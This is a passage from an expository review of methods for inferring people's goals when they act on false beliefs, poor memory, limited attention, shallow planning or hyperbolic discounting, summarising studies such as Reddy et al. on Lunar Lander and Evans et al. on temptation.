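False beliefs matter even more when the observer watches the same person repeatedly. After right turns on ten mornings in a row, an observer who uses ordinary softmax is almost certain that the person wants the exit. An observer who allows for a false belief that lasts all ten mornings, and who never sees where the person ends up, still gives the kitchen a probability of 0.32, higher than after the first turn. Someone who wanted the exit and thought both passages were open would probably have gone the wrong way at least once in ten mornings,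 so ten right turns in a row make the false belief more likely.

In general, as in the food-truck model, the observer considers every combination of a goal *g* and a belief *b*:

$$P(g, b \mid a) \propto P(g)\,P(b)\,P(a \mid b, g), \qquad P(a \mid b, g) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q_g(b,a))$$

Here *Q* is the value the action would have if the belief were true. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a version of this calculation that also averages over possible states of the world, because the observer may not know the true state either.

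### Inferring what someone thinks the controls do

A driver may skid on an icy road because they steered in a way that would have worked on a dry one. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses the term "internal dynamics model" for a person's beliefs about what each action leads to. It cites a classic study which found that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how projectiles move.

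An observer can see what an action did, but not what the person expected it to do. If the person's goal is also unknown, the observer may be unable to infer it from the action. Suppose the kitchen is to a person's left and the exit is to their right, but the person is equally likely to believe this or the reverse. Whichever place they want to reach, they are equally likely to turn left or right, so the direction they turn provides no evidence about their goal.

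The observer can learn more by watching the person do something whose purpose is already known. Suppose a colleague asks the person to fetch a cup from the kitchen, and the person turns right. At β = 0.5, this raises the probability that they have the two places swapped from 0.5 to 0.88. If they later turn right on an errand of their own, and still haven't noticed their mistake, the probability that they intend to go to the kitchen is 0.79.

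Reddy and colleagues' method, inverse soft Q-learning, works in the same way. The person first attempts several tasks with known rewards. The method gives each task *i* its own action values, but assumes that a single internal dynamics model *T* lies behind all of them. If the person follows the soft model described earlier, the values should satisfy the soft Bellman equation with the person's *T* in place of the real one. The amount by which they fail to do so is

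$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma\,V_i(s')\big]$$

The method then searches for the *T* and the action values that together minimise

$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2$$

where π is the softmax policy for each task. The first part is small when the model gives high probabilities to the actions the person actually took. The second part is small when the values are consistent with the beliefs, and ρ sets how much that consistency counts.

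A single task would not be enough. If the observer only saw the person heading for the kitchen, a belief that every step leads straight there could explain any behaviour. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting *T* to outcomes that some available action could produce. The person can then be wrong about which button does what, but cannot expect an outcome that no button can produce.

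The researchers first tested the method on simulated users. One user moved around a grid of 49 squares with the four direction keys mixed up, so that pressing "left" might move them down. The method recovered this user's beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks increased, and more easily when the mix-up was the same everywhere than when it varied from place to place. Another simulated user steered a point as if the keys set its velocity, when they actually set its acceleration. This user kept overshooting the target, and the method correctly recovered the belief that there was no inertia.

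They also tested whether knowing a user's false beliefs helps an observer infer the user's rewards. Standard IRL, which assumes that the user understands the keys, failed to learn the rewards of a user who had mixed them up. When they first estimated the user's beliefs from known tasks and then ran IRL with those beliefs, it recovered the rewards accurately. Learning the beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than the two-stage approach. This fits the general difficulty of separating what people want from the mistakes they make.

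### Landing a spacecraft in the wrong physics

Reddy and colleagues then studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine positions, which gave nine tasks with known rewards. After a short practice, each participant played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first.

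The researchers generated 100 versions of the game's physics to represent what players might believe, with different settings for engine power, game speed and five other properties. Game speed mattered most. The players' actions would have been closer to optimal in a slower game, and the players seemed to underestimate gravity, so they often crashed.

The assistant had no information about which landing site the player was aiming for. It calculated how each of the player's commands would have moved the craft in the slower game, then fired the thrusters that would come closest to producing that movement in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). The craft's average speed fell by 30%, and players took 84 actions a minute, up from 18, which helped them keep the craft stable.

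Players also felt more in control. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant.

The inferred physics clearly helped the players, but this is weaker evidence that they had false beliefs, because someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly would also do better with a slower craft. The study compared the assistant only with no assistance, so any assistant that slowed the craft down might have worked as well. Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest that people may know the real dynamics of a task but plan with a simpler version because the real dynamics are too complicated.

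The players seem to have shared the misunderstanding, if there was one. The assistant learned each player's supposed beliefs from the unassisted rounds of earlier players. When the researchers later fitted a model to that player's own unassisted rounds, they got the same result.

### Inverse rational control

Lunar Lander players can see where their craft is, but in many tasks people have to estimate their own position from unreliable senses, and they may be wrong about how unreliable those senses are. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for such tasks. It starts from the hypothesis that animals choose the best actions according to a flawed internal model, which it calls "rational but not optimal" behaviour. The method infers the internal model and the reward function together.

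In the test task, a target called a firefly blinks on an open plain, and the agent has to steer to where it was and stop there. The plain has no landmarks, so the agent must use the apparent motion of the ground to judge how far it has moved. An agent that overestimates its speed will stop too early, and an observer who assumes that its judgement is accurate might conclude that it wanted to stop where it did.

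The method begins with a family of possible internal models, which differ in a few numbers, such as how noisy the agent thinks its senses are or how much it dislikes effort. Kwon and colleagues train one neural network to act well under every model in the family, then search for the numbers that make the recorded actions most likely. The observer cannot know what the agent sensed at each moment, so the method generates many sequences of sensations the agent might have had and averages over them.

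Kwon and colleagues tested this on simulated agents whose true parameters they knew, and the estimates were close. In an earlier comparison by Reddy and colleagues, learning beliefs and rewards together had worked badly. One likely reason for the difference is that Reddy and colleagues' test allowed a separate reward for every grid square, while the firefly model has only a few unknown parameters.

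Chen, Noel and colleagues applied the method to people in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*. Fourteen autistic and 25 neurotypical participants used a joystick to steer towards fireflies in virtual reality. Autistic participants took more sharply curved paths and accelerated faster at the start. The fitted models reproduced the behaviour of both groups.

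The groups differed little on any single number, such as the penalty for moving the joystick, compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Combinations of numbers separated them better, and the most important number in these was how much rotation participants expected from a given push of the joystick. This makes sense because a sharp turn may mean that someone underestimates how far they have turned, or that they don't mind pushing the joystick hard. The data can show that some combination of the two is at work without showing how much each contributes. The researchers chose the combination that best separated these 39 people, so it may not separate new participants as well.

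*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* applies a similar approach to experiments in which people follow a target on a screen with a mouse. It estimates each person's perceptual uncertainty, their aversion to effort, and how their internal model differs from the way the experiment really works.

### Forgetting

A false belief can come from forgetting as well as from misunderstanding. Someone may have seen the caretaker unlock the left-hand passage yesterday but forgotten it by this morning, so they think it is still locked. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who reason correctly from an unreliable memory.

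Their agent keeps a record of everything it has seen and done. At every step, a memory process corrupts some of the record, at a rate set by a parameter θ. The agent then applies Bayes' rule to the remaining record to form a belief about the state of the world, and uses the softmax rule to favour actions that are good given that belief. It has to recompute the belief from the whole record each time, because losing an old memory undermines every conclusion drawn from it.

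The researchers tested the model in a T-maze, a classic test of working memory. The agent starts in a corridor. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the agent receives a reward if it goes to the end of the maze that has the same object. The reward is larger if it arrives sooner. At each step, every stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of disappearing from the agent's memory.

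With θ = 0, the agent takes one step down to see the object and then goes straight to the correct end. With θ = 0.4, it stays to look at the object several times, which is sensible because it has only a 22% chance of remembering a single sighting after three steps, but a 52% chance of remembering at least one of three equally old sightings. With θ = 0.7, the agent often sets off, forgets what it saw and goes back to check. With θ = 1, it picks an end at random without looking at the object, since looking would only waste time.

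In this model, the extra looks and return trips are good decisions for someone with a poor memory. An observer with a standard model would treat them as random errors. The agent's policy is the best one for its own value of θ, so the agent behaves as though it knows exactly how forgetful it is. People who overestimate their memory, however, would not take the extra looks and would arrive at the wrong end more often.

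To infer θ, the observer has to consider what the person might remember at each moment, and the number of possible memories grows very quickly. Zhu and colleagues use nested particle filtering, which replaces the full set of possibilities with a manageable sample. The observer keeps a set of guesses about θ and, for each guess, a set of records that a person with that forgetting rate might have in mind. After each action, the method does the following:

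1. It adds the latest observation to every imagined record and lets the memory process corrupt it.
2. It works out what someone with that record would believe, and how likely they would be to take the action that the observer saw.
3. It gives more weight to the records that made the action likely, and to the guesses about θ that produced those records.

The researchers ran this on simulated agents with forgetting rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. After 100 steps, the average error in the estimate of θ was 0.0087. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and by 95% after 78. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the rates 0.4 and 0.6 both stayed plausible for a while, because they can lead to similar actions.

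Zhu and colleagues also built a simulated assistant that could remind the agent of what it had seen, for a small penalty, or tell it what to do, for a larger penalty. The assistant learned to leave agents alone when θ was 0.3 or less. It gave moderately forgetful agents both reminders and instructions, and relied more on instructions when θ was 0.9 or more, because those agents would probably forget a reminder immediately.

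The agents in these experiments were all simulated and forgot exactly as the observer assumed. The results show that the calculation works when the memory model is correct, but they provide no evidence that people forget this way. Zhu and colleagues say their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents.

### Leaving things out of the plan

People can also make mistakes about things they know and could easily see. A driver overtaking another car has to consider the car in front and any car in the next lane, but can safely ignore one parked at the roadside. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model people who plan with a simplified picture that leaves some things out, and try to infer from their behaviour what they tend to overlook.

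A simplified picture, or "construal", is a set of objects *C* that the person keeps in mind. The person makes the best plan for a world that contains only those objects, then carries it out in the real world. The probability of choosing a particular construal is

$$P(C) \propto \exp\Big(V(C) - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\, n_i(C)\Big)$$

*V*(*C*) is how well the resulting plan would do in the real world. |*C*| is the number of objects in the construal, and it accounts for the effort of keeping each one in mind. The last part adds the person's biases, where *n* is the number of objects of kind *i* in the construal. A positive weight λ makes the person more likely to attend to such objects, and a negative weight makes the person more likely to ignore them.

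Suppose that taking account of a wet patch on the floor would improve a walker's plan by 4, and the effort of keeping it in mind subtracts 1. The net benefit is 3, and an unbiased walker notices the patch 95% of the time. A bias of −5 against noticing wet patches lowers the total to −2 and the probability of noticing the patch to 12%.

Banerjee and colleagues first tried this in a simulated driving game on a grid. The driver receives 100 for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. Driving over ice has no penalty, but the car slips sideways 40% of the time. In one scenario with two ice patches, a driver who takes everything into account when planning avoids both. A driver with an ice weight of −10 crosses only the less dangerous patch, while a driver with a weight of −100 crosses both and risks sliding into the parked cars.

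To test whether an observer can recover the biases, the researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. They recorded 125 drives per driver across 25 scenarios, then looked for the weights that made those drives most likely. The estimates for ice and cones were accurate over a wide range. The weights for parked cars were harder to recover, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers usually attend to parked cars even if they are biased against it, which leaves little evidence of the bias in their behaviour.

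They again simulated drivers, this time placing 215 of them in ten traffic scenes that Waymo, a driverless car company, had recorded on real roads. Each simulated driver had biases towards or against noticing vehicles that were moving in particular ways, and took account of only one other vehicle at a time. About 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate the biases reliably.

### When no bonus for ice will do

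Standard IRL can explain a driver crossing ice either as a random error or as a sign that something about the ice is rewarding. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether these explanations could reproduce the behaviour of a driver who had overlooked the ice.

They generated 100 drives by a simulated driver with an ice weight of −10 and a cone weight of 10, in a scenario with ice patches between cones. To help IRL, they started it with the true rewards for the goal, the cones and the parked cars, and allowed it to adjust the rationality parameter, the rate of completely random actions, the discount factor and bonus rewards for driving on ice.

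Even the best-fitting version was much more erratic than the driver and sometimes didn't reach the goal. The driver crossed the two ice patches between the cones about equally often, but the fitted model crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The attention-aware model fitted the data much better, as expected, because it had generated them.

IRL has trouble here because it assumes the driver knows that ice is slippery. It can account for the driver crossing the ice by adding a reward for being on it, but the modelled driver still plans for the possibility of sliding, and the size of the reward needed depends on what is nearby. The original driver has no desire to be on the ice and doesn't expect to slide.

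Banerjee and colleagues chose this scenario to show that IRL can fail, so it isn't evidence of how often IRL fails. A more flexible reward function, with a separate number for each move in each square, could also have let a softmax model match how often the driver makes each move in each square. But the model would predict that the driver would keep seeking out the same squares after the ice melted. It would also wrongly imply that there is no reason to warn the driver, who would presumably be glad to know about the ice.

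### What each model needs to know in advance

All of these methods narrow down the possible explanations by treating some of them as already settled.

| Model | What the observer must already know | What the observer infers | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal dynamics (Reddy and colleagues) | The rewards for the training tasks, how the controls really work, and what form the false beliefs can take | What the person thinks their actions do | Simulated users and 12 people |
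| Inverse rational control (Kwon and colleagues) | How the task really works, and a family of possible internal models and rewards | The person's internal model and rewards | Simulated agents, and later the 39 people studied by Chen and colleagues |
| Memory decay (Zhu and colleagues) | The reward, how the task works, and how forgetting works | The forgetting rate and current beliefs | Simulated agents |
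| Limited attention (Banerjee and colleagues) | The reward, how the task works, and which kinds of bias are possible | The strength of each bias | Simulated agents |

Three of the four models can learn about people's mistakes only from behaviour whose rewards are already known. An observer can meet this requirement by giving people set tasks, as in Lunar Lander, but then has to assume that they make the same mistakes when they pursue their own goals. The internal dynamics model also assumes that the person's beliefs don't change. This may be true of someone who has practised with a machine and still finds it awkward, but not of someone who is quickly getting better at using it. The attention model has a similar restriction, because the driver chooses one construal at the start and keeps it even if a new hazard appears.

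If the model omits the true cause of a mistake, the observer will attribute the behaviour to whichever cause in the model fits best. In the T-maze, someone might remember the object but go back to look because they like to be sure. To the observer, they would seem to have a poor memory, and the assistant would keep reminding them of something they already knew.

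## Mistakes from limited planning and inconsistent time preferences

Someone who knows exactly where everything is can still make mistakes by not thinking far enough ahead. A chess player can see every piece, but with about thirty possible moves at each turn, looking two moves ahead for each side means considering about 810,000 sequences. People have to leave most of these out.

### How far ahead people look

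In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) used a much smaller task to study what people leave out when planning. 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. They won or lost a fixed amount on each move, and tried to earn as much as possible in a sequence of two to eight moves. Eight moves allow 256 sequences. On half of the trials, participants had to choose the whole sequence before making the first move.

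The largest gain was 140, and the largest loss was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. People in the first group could always avoid the large loss without earning less overall. In the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes included the large loss because it led to a larger gain.

A model that evaluates every sequence to the end correctly predicted 77% of the person's key presses, compared with 50% for guessing. The fit improved when the researchers added a chance, at each step of an imagined sequence, that the person stops looking ahead and counts the rest as zero. A 10% chance of stopping works like a discount factor of 0.9, because each further step counts for 10% less than the one before.

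It improved again when the chance of stopping was higher just after a large loss, a tendency the researchers call pruning. Suppose a loss of 70 leads to a gain of 140. The sequence is worth 70, but someone who stops thinking at the loss half the time would value it at 0 on average. No single discount factor can reproduce this, because the same person would give the same gain more weight if it came after a small loss.

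The best model also included an attraction to boxes where people had often won before. With one move left, people in a certain box could gain 20 by going one way or lose 20 by going the other. On about 40% of these trials they chose the loss, because that move usually led to a big win. The best model predicted 91% of choices, so the improvement from 77% is not all due to pruning.

For 40 of the 46 participants, the estimated chance that they stopped planning further along a path ("pruned" it) was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. People pruned about as much whether or not it cost them money, which suggests that pruning is a reflex rather than a sensible way to save effort. They also gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains, but this did not explain the pruning. An observer who assumes full planning would see them avoid the large loss and overestimate how much they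 dislike losses.

Planning depth also varies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) for the finding that time pressure can make planning shallower. In a three-stage decision task, a mixture of depths fitted people's choices better than any single depth.

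van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a board game that is simpler than chess but harder than most laboratory tasks. Players planned further ahead as they became more skilled, and also when they had more time for each move. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place this result in a long debate about whether experts mainly search further or mainly recognise good patterns. Either could produce better moves, so good play alone does not prove deep planning.

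### Planning a little at a time

An observer can put limited planning into the likelihood by modelling the search itself. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, describe a person who makes part of a plan, carries it out, and then plans again:

1. The person draws a budget, which is the number of situations they will consider before they stop thinking. Very small and very large budgets are both unlikely.
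2. They explore possible futures, usually starting from the ones that look most promising.
3. When the budget runs out, they follow the plan to the last situation they picked.
4. At the end of the plan, or if something unexpected happens, they draw a new budget and start again.

In the second step, the probability of exploring further from a situation *s* is

$$P(\text{explore } s) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{c(s) + h(s,g)}{\tau}\right)$$

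where *c* is the cost of getting to *s*, *h* is a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal *g*, and τ sets how random the search is. This is the softmax rule again, but it now applies to what the person thinks about and not to what they do.

The researchers tested the model in a maze with coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. Suppose the red gem is behind two doors and the person has one key. The rough guess ignores doors, so someone with a small budget may use the key on the first door and get stuck at the second. They can no longer reach the gem, but they are unlikely to have opened that door unless they wanted it.

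A standard softmax observer tends to draw the opposite conclusion. Someone who planned perfectly for the red gem would have collected more keys before opening the door, so opening it looks like a very large mistake for that goal. The observer then shifts probability towards another gem that the person can still reach.

To infer the goal, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a particle filter, like the one for forgetful agents. Each guess combines a goal with a partial plan, and the observer extends the plan only when the person reaches its end. The observer drops guesses that fit badly and sometimes tries a goal close to where the person is now.

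This avoids working out a complete policy for every goal in advance. In the gem mazes, the method needed about 3 seconds of preparation, while a standard Bayesian method spent 55 minutes and still had no usable action values.

Eight people watched ten walks through these mazes, six of which included a detour or a failure, and judged which gem the walker wanted. The model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a softmax observer. The softmax observer had the advantage of seeing the complete walks in advance, which it needed to calculate its values. But the researchers fixed its β at 1 instead of fitting it to people's judgements, which may explain some of the gap.

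Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also had five people solve puzzles. Three quarters of the way through, the observer's best guess at their goal was right 79% of the time in mazes with three gems, and 73% of the time in a game with five possible words. So the method works on some real behaviour, but these figures don't show that it works better than softmax.

A later version, in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), combines the two kinds of error. The modelled person uses a limited search to improve their estimates of the action values, then chooses an action by applying softmax to those estimates.

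### Misspelt words and dropped blocks

People can also plan well for slightly the wrong goal, or plan well and then not follow the plan. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds both possibilities. At each step, the modelled person has a small chance of confusing the goal with a similar one, or of correcting an earlier confusion, and a small chance of doing something other than what they planned.

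The length of a detour helps to tell these mistakes apart. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys may have taken that step by accident. If they walk all the way to the bus stop first, they probably didn't think of the keys when they planned the trip.

In one experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one example, the agent meant to spell "pear" but stacked "paer". People recognised the intended word at once, but a softmax observer favoured "reap" because "paer" is fewer moves from "reap" than from "pear".

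The full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.86 across all the block-stacking examples and 0.87 in a similar experiment with 18 people and the gem mazes. Although the researchers fitted the softmax model's β this time, the full model still did better overall in both experiments.

However, the simple model was good enough for some mistakes. In the mazes, it did slightly better than the full model when the agent took only a few false steps. It also did well on planning mistakes in the block game, probably because the agent could undo them in one or two moves. Modelling the search matters most when the agent follows a bad plan for so long that random slips can't explain its behaviour.

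Participants could infer the goals without diagnosing the mistakes. When asked, they correctly identified slips in the block game only 20% of the time. The researchers designed the behaviour, as they did for the aliens in the maze, so the results don't show how often people make each kind of mistake.

### Inferring how much someone thinks

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) objects that softmax makes the probability of an action depend only on how good the actions are, not on how hard that is to work out.

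Suppose a person at the junction wants to reach the kitchen, has β = 0.5, and counts steps only up to some limit. With a limit of 3, left and right both seem to take 3 steps, so the person turns left half the time. With a limit of 5, right seems to take 5 steps, so they turn left 73% of the time. With a limit of 7, they see the true difference of 4 steps and turn left 88% of the time.

Now suppose that at another junction the kitchen is 1 step away to the left and 5 to the right. The difference is again 4 steps, but someone who can plan only 5 steps ahead still takes the full difference into account, and turns left 88% of the time. Ordinary softmax predicts the same behaviour at both junctions, because its predictions depend only on the difference.

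Jacob and colleagues treat the limit as a hidden budget *b* and average over its possible values:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_b P(b)\,P(a \mid s, R, b)$$

Here *R* is the reward function, and *P*(*b*) can differ between people or situations. If the observer at the original junction thinks budgets of 3 and 7 are equally likely, a left turn raises the probability of the kitchen from 0.5 to 0.69 rather than 0.88. Considering many budgets takes little extra work, because a search that looks 20 steps ahead also produces the results for every shorter search.

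The first test used mazes with five exits and simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The budget model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for softmax. It also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the fitted values of β hardly differed between the agents. But the agents followed the budget model exactly, so these results show only that the inference works when its assumptions are true.

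The second test used 46,994 rounds of a language game between real people. A speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker uses the colour's ordinary name, but one who thinks a step further might call a purple patch "blue" because another patch is also purple. The budget is the number of these reasoning steps.

Here the budget hardly affected accuracy. The models identified the speaker's colour between 82.7% and 84% of the time, whether they used a budget, a softmax parameter or neither. Judging by the inferred budgets, the weakest players seemed to speak only literally, while stronger players sometimes took the listener into account. When the researchers grouped rounds by difficulty, they found signs that players considered the listener only in the hardest rounds.

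For chess, the budget is the number of positions that a search program examines before it chooses a move. The model predicted 44.2% of human moves when it used a separate budget distribution for each level of player. A model that instead varied how much the search relied on initial estimates predicted 43.8%, and one without search predicted 42.1%. The model inferred larger budgets for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time.

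These patterns suggest that the budget measures something real, even though it adds little to accuracy. It is easy to interpret in chess because the observer already knows that both players want to win. If the observer doesn't know the goal either, someone who passes up a distant reward may not have seen it or may not want it.

### Foresight that changes with the situation

A pedestrian might look further ahead on an empty pavement than in the middle of traffic. Kim and colleagues allow for this by learning several policies that share one reward function but look different distances ahead. Their method trains a network to distinguish people's actions from the policies' actions, and turns what it learns into the reward. The policy for depth *h* adds up this reward over at most *h* steps and uses a learned estimate for everything after that. (They leave out potential-based shaping, because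 the potentials no longer cancel when the sum stops early.)

Another network, the router, then gives each depth a weight that depends on the current state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\,\pi^h(a \mid s)$$

They applied this to two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a road with traffic. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. The pedestrian policies looked 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead, and the highway policies looked between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's, in maps or traffic scenarios not used in its training.

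| Model | Pedestrian crossing | Highway overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL with a full horizon | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Several depths, same weights throughout an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Several depths, weights depending on the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation without a reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Letting the weights change within an episode accounts for 0.030 of the improvement in the first task and 0.043 in the second. The comparison is fair in that the version with constant weights uses the same set of policies and requires as much training. Most of the remaining improvement for pedestrians came from replacing the full horizon with a single short one.

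As in Minecraft, direct imitation predicted people's actions best. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time until a collision did as well as imitation. The advantage of the new model is that it also provides a reward function.

However, that reward function was similar to the one from standard IRL. The two correlated at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, only slightly less than rewards from separate training runs of the same method. The better model of planning therefore changed predictions of people's behavior much more than conclusions about what they wanted. Both rewards could still be wrong, since the two methods could make the same error.

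The inferred depths are also hard to interpret. Near other vehicles, the router shifted towards shallower policies for pedestrians but deeper ones for drivers. On the highway, more impulsive people showed a larger shift (a correlation of 0.42 after allowing for their scores). But the measured shift was only weakly consistent between training runs, so the correlation is weak evidence at best. Kim and colleagues call the depth a proxy for foresight, and suggest testing this by putting participants under time pressure.

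### Preferences that reverse as rewards get closer

In all of these models, the person wants the same thing throughout and only fails to work out how to get it. People also abandon good plans that they understand. Suppose someone is walking along a corridor with a snack machine and, three steps beyond it, a canteen. The snack is worth 6 and the canteen meal is worth 10. The person can have only one, and walking carries no penalty.

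Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward *r* that is *d* steps away the value

$$V = \frac{r}{1 + kd}$$

where *k* sets how quickly the value falls with delay. Let *k* be 1. When the machine is five steps away and the canteen eight, the snack has a value of 6/6 = 1.00 and the meal 10/9 = 1.11, so the person intends to go to the canteen. At the machine, the snack has a value of 6 and the meal only 10/4 = 2.5. The preference reverses between four and three steps from the machine, although the person has learned nothing new.

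Exponential discounting, which uses the factor γ, cannot produce this reversal. With the machine *d* steps away, the value of the snack divided by the value of the meal is

$$\frac{6\,\gamma^{d}}{10\,\gamma^{d+3}} = \frac{0.6}{\gamma^{3}}$$

The distance *d* cancels out. With γ = 0.9 the ratio is 0.82, so the person prefers the meal at every distance. With γ = 0.8 it is 1.17, so they always prefer the snack. Under hyperbolic discounting, the ratio is 0.9 from five steps away and 2.4 at the machine, so the person prefers the meal at first and then switches to the snack. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) explain in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* that such reversals are possible because the preference depends on when the person chooses.

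Adding softmax errors to exponential discounting doesn't solve the problem. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, someone standing at the machine buys the snack 34% of the time. An observer using this model has to treat every purchase as a random error, even if the person buys the snack every day. With hyperbolic discounting and the same β, the person buys the snack 85% of the time.

### Planning for your own temptation

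The discounting formula doesn't settle what people expect of themselves. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, distinguish two kinds of person. A naive person expects to go on valuing things as they do now, while a sophisticated person predicts their own change of mind. For both, the expected value of an action at delay *d* is

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\left[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\right]$$

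where *U* is the undiscounted reward and *a′* is the action that the person expects to take next. The two kinds differ only in how they predict *a′*. A naive person predicts the choice that looks best from the present, with delay *d* + 1. A sophisticated person resets the delay to zero, because that is how they will see things when the time comes. Both then choose their actual action by softmax, with *d* = 0.

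Suppose both people are eight steps from the snack machine, and a second route to the canteen avoids the machine but is two steps longer. The naive person compares the snack (6/9 = 0.67) with the meal by the direct route (10/12 = 0.83), takes the direct route, and ends up with the snack. The sophisticated person knows they would end up with the snack on the direct route, so they compare the snack (0.67) with the meal by the longer route (10/14 = 0.71) and take the longer route.

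The detour works only if the person decides early enough. From five steps away, the snack is worth 1.00 and taking a two-step detour to the meal is worth only 0.91, so even a sophisticated person goes for the snack.

A short planning horizon could also explain the naive person's purchase. Someone at the machine who plans only two steps ahead doesn't consider the canteen. But a short horizon doesn't explain why anyone would take the longer corridor, which requires thinking about a temptation they haven't reached yet. A reminder about the canteen may help a short-sighted person, but the tempted person already has the canteen in mind.

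### Passing the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a small town that has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical doughnut shops. Alice takes the shortest route to the café but goes into the second doughnut shop on the way. This makes no sense if she simply wanted doughnuts, because the other doughnut shop was closer to where she started, or if she simply wanted to go to the café. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the second doughnut shop.

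Their observer uses Bayes' rule to compare many combinations of the person's rewards, beliefs, type (time-consistent, naive or sophisticated), discount rate *k* and level of softmax noise. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can describe food that is especially tempting when it is close.

The observer concludes that Alice is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the doughnuts, or she would not have set off towards it. But it can't be worth very much more, or she would have walked past the shop.

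A failure can therefore reveal both a lower and an upper limit on what something is worth. Suppose that five steps before the machine, the person in the corridor tells a colleague they would rather have the canteen meal, but then buys the snack. If the snack is worth 6, *k* is 1 and the person makes no random errors, the meal must be worth between 9 and 24. If *k* is 0.5, the range is about 8.6 to 15. The observer has to infer the reward and the discount rate together, because a more valuable meal fits the same behaviour if the person is also more impatient.

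If the noodle shop turns out to be closed, Beth's walk has another explanation. She may have wanted noodles, gone to the shop believing it was open, and then settled for the café. The observer considers both this explanation and the possibility that she was avoiding temptation.

Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two trips that suggested a preference for the café, followed by one of the two walks. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

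Temptation was less prominent in the second experiment, where people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier trips. They more often suggested that the walker didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, falsely believed the noodle shop was open, or preferred one doughnut shop to the other. The model also ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above time inconsistency, because temptation explains the walks only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

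In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one, taking Beth's longer route to the café. An observer who ignores time inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54% of participants thought the person did. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so participants may have been evenly split. The result still suggests that many people don't just count choices, but it only weakly supports the model's exact answer.

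All three experiments use people's judgements as the standard, and Evans and colleagues themselves call for other ways to evaluate such algorithms.

Their model also defines a person's preference as the reward before discounting, which favours the person's original plan to go to the café over their later choice to stop for a doughnut. This definition seems right for their example of a smoker who wants to quit and regrets every cigarette, but it is less obviously right for someone who enjoys the doughnut and has no regrets. People with and without regrets could act identically, so an assistant needs other evidence, such as regret or an explicit request, to decide which preference to serve.

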